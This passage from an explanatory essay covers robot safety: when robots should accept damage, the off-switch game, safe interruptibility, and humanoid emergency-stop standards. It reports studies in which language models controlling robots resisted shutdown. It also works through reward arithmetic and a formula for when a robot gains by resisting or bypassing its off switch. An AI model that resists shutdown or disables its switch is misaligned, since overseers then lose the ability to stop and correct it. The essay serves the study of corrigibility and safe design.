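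Google DeepMind's more recent safety work focuses on tests. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes several layers of protection, from reasoning about whether an instruction is safe to low-level collision avoidance. It also introduces the ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which includes the test of body limits described earlier. According to *ARC*, every major model in the 2025 test broke such limits at least 30% of the time. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* adds that smaller models and models given less time to compute typically did worse, which matters for robots that have to respond quickly.

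The benchmark's successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a planner refuses unsafe commands to the model that moves the robot. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) explains that it also tests whether the planner can predict that a task is impossible and whether it asks for human help when uncertain. The oven example favours asking for help. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for the new planner, reports significant gains in following safety instructions. Neither document ranks the robot's own protection against obeying an order, so *AutoRT* still has the clearest published ranking.

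Tests of refusal also tend to concern harm to people. *Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six language models control of a two-armed robot and tested them with four kinds of unsafe instruction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. These refusals don't show how the models would respond to an order that endangered only the robot.

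A test of whether a planner weighs the risk of damage against the reason for an order would have to count both unnecessary refusals and unnecessary damage. Researchers could give the planner four versions of the same order, combining a 10% or 30% chance of damage with a routine or urgent reason. A planner that weighs the two well should refuse only the routine order with the 30% risk. It has learned strict self-protection if it refuses all four versions, or strict obedience if it accepts them all.

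### When the robot should accept damage

A robot should sometimes accept serious damage, even without an order. If a shelf is about to fall on a child and a robot can hold it up, the robot should do so even if it might lose an arm. Losing a robot is better than losing a person, which is also why police forces send robots to examine suspected bombs.

*AutoRT*'s constitution would lead to the wrong decision here. Its first rule forbids injuring a human, but letting the shelf fall doesn't count as injuring the child because the rule omits Asimov's inaction clause. The second rule requires the robot to protect itself. If someone orders the robot to hold up the shelf, it has to refuse, because obeying orders ranks last. Under Asimov's original laws, it would have to help even without an order. The modified ranking was reasonable for robots that picked up snacks and sponges under supervision, but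 designers shouldn't copy it into a robot that works in a hospital or a burning building. The fire extinguisher that was too heavy to lift is a milder example of the same problem.

The right ranking in the planner doesn't help if a lower layer overrides the decision. A robot holding up a shelf senses strong pressure on its skin and high force in its joints. A withdrawal reflex would pull its arms away and drop the shelf on the child, and going limp would have the same result. The planner must therefore be able to suspend the reflexes during a rescue, and the firmware cut-offs need enough margin for the robot to finish.

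A care robot could face a smaller version of this conflict much more often. Suppose one of its motors is close to its temperature limit while the robot is lifting a patient, and lowering the patient safely will heat the motor a few degrees past that limit. The robot should still lower the patient safely, then let the motor cool. A policy that drops the patient to cool the motor would put protecting the robot above the patient's safety.

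If robots sacrifice themselves in emergencies, people can invent an emergency to get one destroyed. The robot at the table edge accepted a promise it couldn't check, and a rescue robot may have to act on a stranger's shout that someone is trapped. Suppose the robot is worth 20 points and saving a person is worth 10,000. Even if only one call in a hundred is genuine, answering all of them loses at most 100 robots, or 2,000 points, for each person saved, so the robot should still go. Reserving such orders for an administrator, as Briggs and Scheutz do with some tasks, would prevent most of the abuse, but the administrator may not be there in an emergency.

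Self-preservation can still be right if other people depend on the robot. Suppose a robot in a collapsed building is certain to save one person if it attempts a rescue that would destroy it. If it stays intact, it has a 50% chance of saving each of three others, or 1.5 people on average. The amended rule in *SciFi-Benchmark* is meant to allow for this by making an exception when the robot would permanently lose its ability to protect human life. But a destroyed robot always loses that ability, so the exception, read literally, lets the robot save itself whenever a rescue would destroy it, even if nobody else is in danger. The exception should apply only when the robot can identify other people who need its help.

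A damaged robot can also endanger the person it is protecting. A humanoid that shields someone from a blow may fall on them, and a crushed battery can catch fire. In such cases, protecting the robot's body is part of protecting the person, and the planner has to include both risks when choosing how to help.

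## Orders to stop or switch off

Switching a robot off doesn't necessarily damage it, so an order to switch off differs from an order to reach into a hot oven. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a dispute about whether machines would resist an order to switch off. Some commentators saw no reason for a machine to resist unless someone had programmed it to preserve itself. Others replied that almost any goal would give a machine a reason, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the paper, gave the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee and can't do so if it is switched off.

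A damage penalty alone gives a robot no incentive to stay on, because a robot that is off takes no damage.

### What staying on is worth

Suppose a robot has 50 steps of work left, each step does 0.2 points of damage, and a person is about to switch it off. The table compares the robot's total reward in the two cases, without discounting.

| What the reward contains | Stays on | Switched off now | Gain from staying on |
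|---|---|---|---|
| Damage penalty only | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Task reward of 1 per step only | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Task reward and damage penalty | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Damage penalty and a bonus of 0.5 per step for staying upright | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Damage penalty, with switch-off counted as 30 points of damage | −10 | −30 | 20 |

With only a damage penalty, the robot scores higher if it is off. If it could press its own switch, training would teach it to do so, for the same reason that an energy penalty can teach a robot to crash. The task reward makes staying on worth 50 points, and the damage penalty reduces that gain to 40. If damage exceeded 1 point per step, the gain would disappear. In these cases, damage avoidance reduces the robot's incentive to resist switch-off, contrary to the claim that it makes robots resist.

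Designers can also create the incentive without a task reward. Many walking robots receive points just for staying upright or in operation. HLO-AMP gives 5 points per step, which would add up to 250 points here. Counting switch-off as damage has a similar effect, and designers might do this by accident if they give every run that ends early the same penalty as a fall.

Even a large incentive has no effect unless the robot can act on it. Resisting pays only if

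(p₀ − p₁)V > c

where p₀ is the chance of switch-off if the robot carries on as usual, p₁ the chance if it resists, V the gain from staying on and c what the resistance costs. If the robot could cut the chance from 50% to 10% with 40 points at stake, resisting would be worth up to 16 points. If none of its actions affects the switch, p₀ and p₁ are equal and resisting is worth nothing.

The robot also has to foresee the switch-off. A walking policy that receives only joint angles, speeds and a commanded direction cannot detect a person reaching for a button. Training must also have included switch-offs that some actions made less likely, or the policy could not have learned those actions. A walking policy trained in a simulator without an off switch therefore has not learned to resist one, whatever its reward.

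A planner based on a language model can meet these conditions without such training, because it can read about a switch, see it through a camera and reason about the consequences. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that language models controlling a robot sometimes failed to accept shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this less frequent in simulation but did not eliminate it. The robot's task was to patrol, and the report mentions no damage penalty.

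Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined similar behaviour in a language model that was not controlling a robot. The paper traced the behaviour to a misguided attempt to finish the task, and found that it stopped when the prompt made clear that accepting shutdown took priority. This fits the table, in which the task reward supplies the incentive, but the study covered only one model in one test environment.

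A withdrawal reflex could make a robot harder to switch off even if the robot has no incentive to resist. If the Prague arm's stop button were under one of its skin pads, the arm might pull away from the finger pressing it. Designers can prevent this by putting the button on a wall or a hand-held control and giving the stop signal priority over the reflexes.

### The off-switch game

One way to remove the incentive to resist being switched off is to compensate the robot for the reward it loses. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions an earlier proposal of this kind by Armstrong. The robot with a task reward and a damage penalty would receive 40 points if a person switched it off at the start, or 16 points if they did so with 20 steps left. If the compensation is too small, the robot still gains by resisting, and if it is too large, the robot gains by getting itself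 switched off. Even the exact amount only makes the robot indifferent, so it has no reason to keep the switch working.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for a positive reason for a robot to let a person switch it off. In their off-switch game, the robot tries to maximise what an action is worth to a person, but doesn't know that value. It can act at once and bypass the switch, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. Being off is worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game with a first step in which the action's value is drawn at random and only the person learns it.

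Suppose a robot is about to carry a box down a staircase. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this is worth 10 points to its owner. There is a 30% chance that the stairs are wet, in which case a fall would make the action worth −10. Acting at once is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4

If the owner knows whether the stairs are wet and always decides correctly, the owner stops only the harmful trips, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot gains 3 points by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

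The result depends on the person's decision carrying information. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of the stairs, waiting would be worth only 2 points and the robot should act at once. Real people fall somewhere in between. The paper represents their mistakes in the same way as Milli and colleagues, so the probability that the person lets the action go ahead is

1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

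where U is the action's value and β is again higher for a more erratic person. With β = 10, the owner allows 73% of the good trips and 27% of the bad ones, and waiting is worth about 4.3 points, slightly more than acting. With β = 20, it is worth about 3.2 and the robot does better by bypassing the switch.

A confident robot has less reason to wait. If it is 99% sure that the stairs are dry, acting is worth 9.8 points, while waiting for the owner with β = 10 is worth about 7.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that acting without waiting is sometimes right. In their example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly confident would also keep a sensible adult from switching it off.

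Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. The paper's simulations also show that the more actions the robot can choose from, the more value it loses when designers strengthen its incentive to wait. The game covers a single decision, and the person's choice is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn about the stairs another way and then decide for itself.

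None of this applies to a robot trained on a fixed reward such as r − λp. It doesn't estimate what its owner wants, so the owner reaching for the switch doesn't change its estimate of what staying on is worth. To use the result, designers would have to treat the reward as evidence about the owner's wishes, as Milli and colleagues do with orders.

### Interruptions during learning

A robot that keeps learning while people interrupt it can develop a bias, even if it never touches its off switch. In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for the outdoor job to 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers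 wanted it to go out.

Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, instead of something that happens to it. During the interruption, another policy chooses the robot's actions, such as standing still. A learning method is safely interruptible if the robot's ordinary policy still approaches the policy that would be best if there were no further interruptions.

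A method passes or fails this test depending on how it calculates the value of an action. Suppose a step brings no immediate reward and leads to a state where carrying on is worth 10 points and standing still is worth 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, Q-learning's target for the step is 9 even if an operator then makes the robot stand still, because Q-learning always uses the value of the best next action. Sarsa uses the next action the robot actually takes, so its target is 9 without an interruption and 0 with one. If the operator interrupts half the time, Sarsa's average target is 4.5. A Sarsa robot would then avoid the operator by taking another route worth 6 points, while a Q-learning robot would not. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the robot's ordinary policy instead of the forced action.

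The proofs need assumptions that a fragile body violates. There must be a finite number of states, the robot must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must try every action in every state again and again. A robot that snaps a leg can't return to its earlier states. The operator also can't interrupt the robot every time, since it would never explore what lies beyond the interruption. In one of the schedules, the chance that a requested interruption takes effect at a given step is

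1 − c/log t

where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the robot would still ignore the request in about 7% of steps after a million steps, or five and a half hours at 50 steps a second. This may be tolerable for correcting a robot's work, but an emergency stop has to take effect every time.

Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily have this property. PPO is one of these methods, so the guarantee doesn't cover most of the walking robots described earlier. This matters little in practice, because those robots learn in simulation and their policies then stay fixed, so designers can add interruptions afterward without changing what the robots have learned. It would matter more for robots that keep learning while they work.

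The paper also leaves scheduled interruptions to future work. A robot due to switch off at 2 a.m. every night should not resist, but it should avoid being halfway through a task at that time. A two-legged robot would also need to sit down beforehand.

### When cutting the power causes a fall

An emergency stop on a fixed industrial arm can cut the power (a category 0 stop), and the arm comes to rest where it is. But a humanoid needs power to balance. An IEEE study group (2025) warns that a humanoid may not be safe even with all its joints braked, because the locked pose may be unstable.

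A fall can injure people nearby as well as damage the robot. If the centre of mass of a 60-kilogram robot drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 410 joules (60 × 9.8 × 0.7). If the robot kneels first and its centre of mass then drops by 0.2 metres, the fall releases about 120 joules. The IEEE group suggests classifying robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

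| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | cuts power to everything at once |
| 1 | uses brakes to take the energy out of the motion |
| 2 | curls up to take less space and cover dangerous surfaces, whatever is around it |
| 3 | observes its surroundings, then plans and moves to a safe state |
| 4 | always moves in such a way that a failure or power loss would not endanger people |

A variant of level 3 keeps enough power in the joints to complete the movement after the main supply fails. Level 4 is the most demanding because it restricts ordinary work. For example, the robot would have to hold its body so that it would collapse away from the nearest person if the power failed.

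A robot keeps moving during a controlled stop. Most safety standards require that a stop introduce no new hazards, but IEEE points out that a humanoid may have to take a step or swing an arm to avoid falling, and either movement could hit someone. If a person's hand is trapped in the robot's grip, even a second of balancing may be too long. Cutting power to the arms alone would release the hand sooner, but humanoids also use their arms to balance.

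The controlled stop also depends on software, which may itself have failed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". Cutting the power works on a fixed arm whatever its software is doing, and certifiers can approve it today. But a walking robot's safe state is a balanced standstill that the control policy has to maintain, and there is no certified way to reach it.

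Researchers are therefore training programs that estimate whether a robot can still stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses a fixed fallback controller that takes over when someone presses the stop button. A neural network learns to identify the states from which this controller can bring the robot to a safe posture without a fall, and the team ran the network on a real Unitree G1. Such a monitor could signal the robot to slow down before it enters a state from which it can't stop safely.

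*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) also trains the stopping policy, and uses a separate rule to decide whether to attempt a stop or switch to a protective fall. In simulation, the policy brought a G1 to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recorded human motion and not used in training. A robot stopped once a day from states like these would fail to reach a stable stand about once every four weeks. Stopping during ordinary work should be easier, but a 96.4% success rate is still far below the reliability that standards require of a safety function.

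### What the standards cover

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. In a reader's comment at The Robot Report, Akshay Chalana explains that the old version excluded robots on mobile platforms, while the new one excludes only their mobility. The standard can therefore cover a humanoid's arms but not the danger of the robot falling over. IEEE similarly found that the specialised robot standards assume a base that is fixed or stands by itself.

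The reliability requirements of ISO 10218 are also hard to apply to balance. Under the standard, the most important safety functions typically have to meet "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate this rate for a relay or a brake, but a humanoid can fall even when no component has failed, because its balance depends on its posture, the floor and whatever has just pushed it. The IEEE group recommends measuring success rates in standard tests, as developers of driverless cars do, but there are no agreed tests yet.

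Other standards address the problem only in part. The American standard R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots doesn't exclude legs, but it covers tipping over only when a heavy or badly placed load causes it. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, requires designers to minimise falling and refers them to tests for wheelchairs.

ISO is drafting a standard for balancing robots, 25785-1. It covers industrial robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or a shop. The draft was at the committee stage in June 2026. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) reports that the standard was expected to be completed within four years of its proposal.

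### How manufacturers arrange a stop

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the company's two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this introduced a new hazard because Digit fell whenever communication with the controller failed.

The next version carried its safety controller on board, in a small industrial computer separate from the main control system, so that it could still work if the main software failed. Agility also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and then cuts the power, according to Automation World. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* adds that the motors keep their power until Digit can stop without falling over. The same stop now takes effect if communication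 fails. Agility still did not consider this enough to protect people nearby, and kept the robots behind barriers.

Digit 5, unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without barriers. It monitors its surroundings for people and avoids them, stops or sits down. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, jokes that it cowers when a person comes round a corner. The robot is responding to the presence of a person, not to a pain signal, and the purpose is to protect that person. Lowering itself also reduces damage to the robot if the power fails, because it has less far to fall.

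A controlled stop can also weaken a robot's incentive to resist being switched off. Suppose a training simulator includes power cuts, and each one makes the robot fall and take 30 points of damage. This has the same effect as a rule that counts switch-off as damage. A robot with only a damage penalty would score −30 if a person cut the power and −10 if it stayed on, so it would have a reason to avoid the switch. If it can sit down first and take only 1 point of damage, it scores −1 by stopping and that reason disappears. With a task reward of 1 per step, the controlled stop lowers the advantage of staying on from 70 points to 41, and the remaining incentive comes from the task.

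A robot that takes two more steps after someone presses the stop button may be keeping its balance or continuing its task, and an observer can't always tell which. A timer in the separate safety controller can limit the consequences by cutting the power after a fixed delay, whatever the policy is doing. The delay has to be long enough for the robot to sit down, or it will fall during stops it could have completed, but short enough to limit the danger to people nearby if a faulty robot keeps moving.
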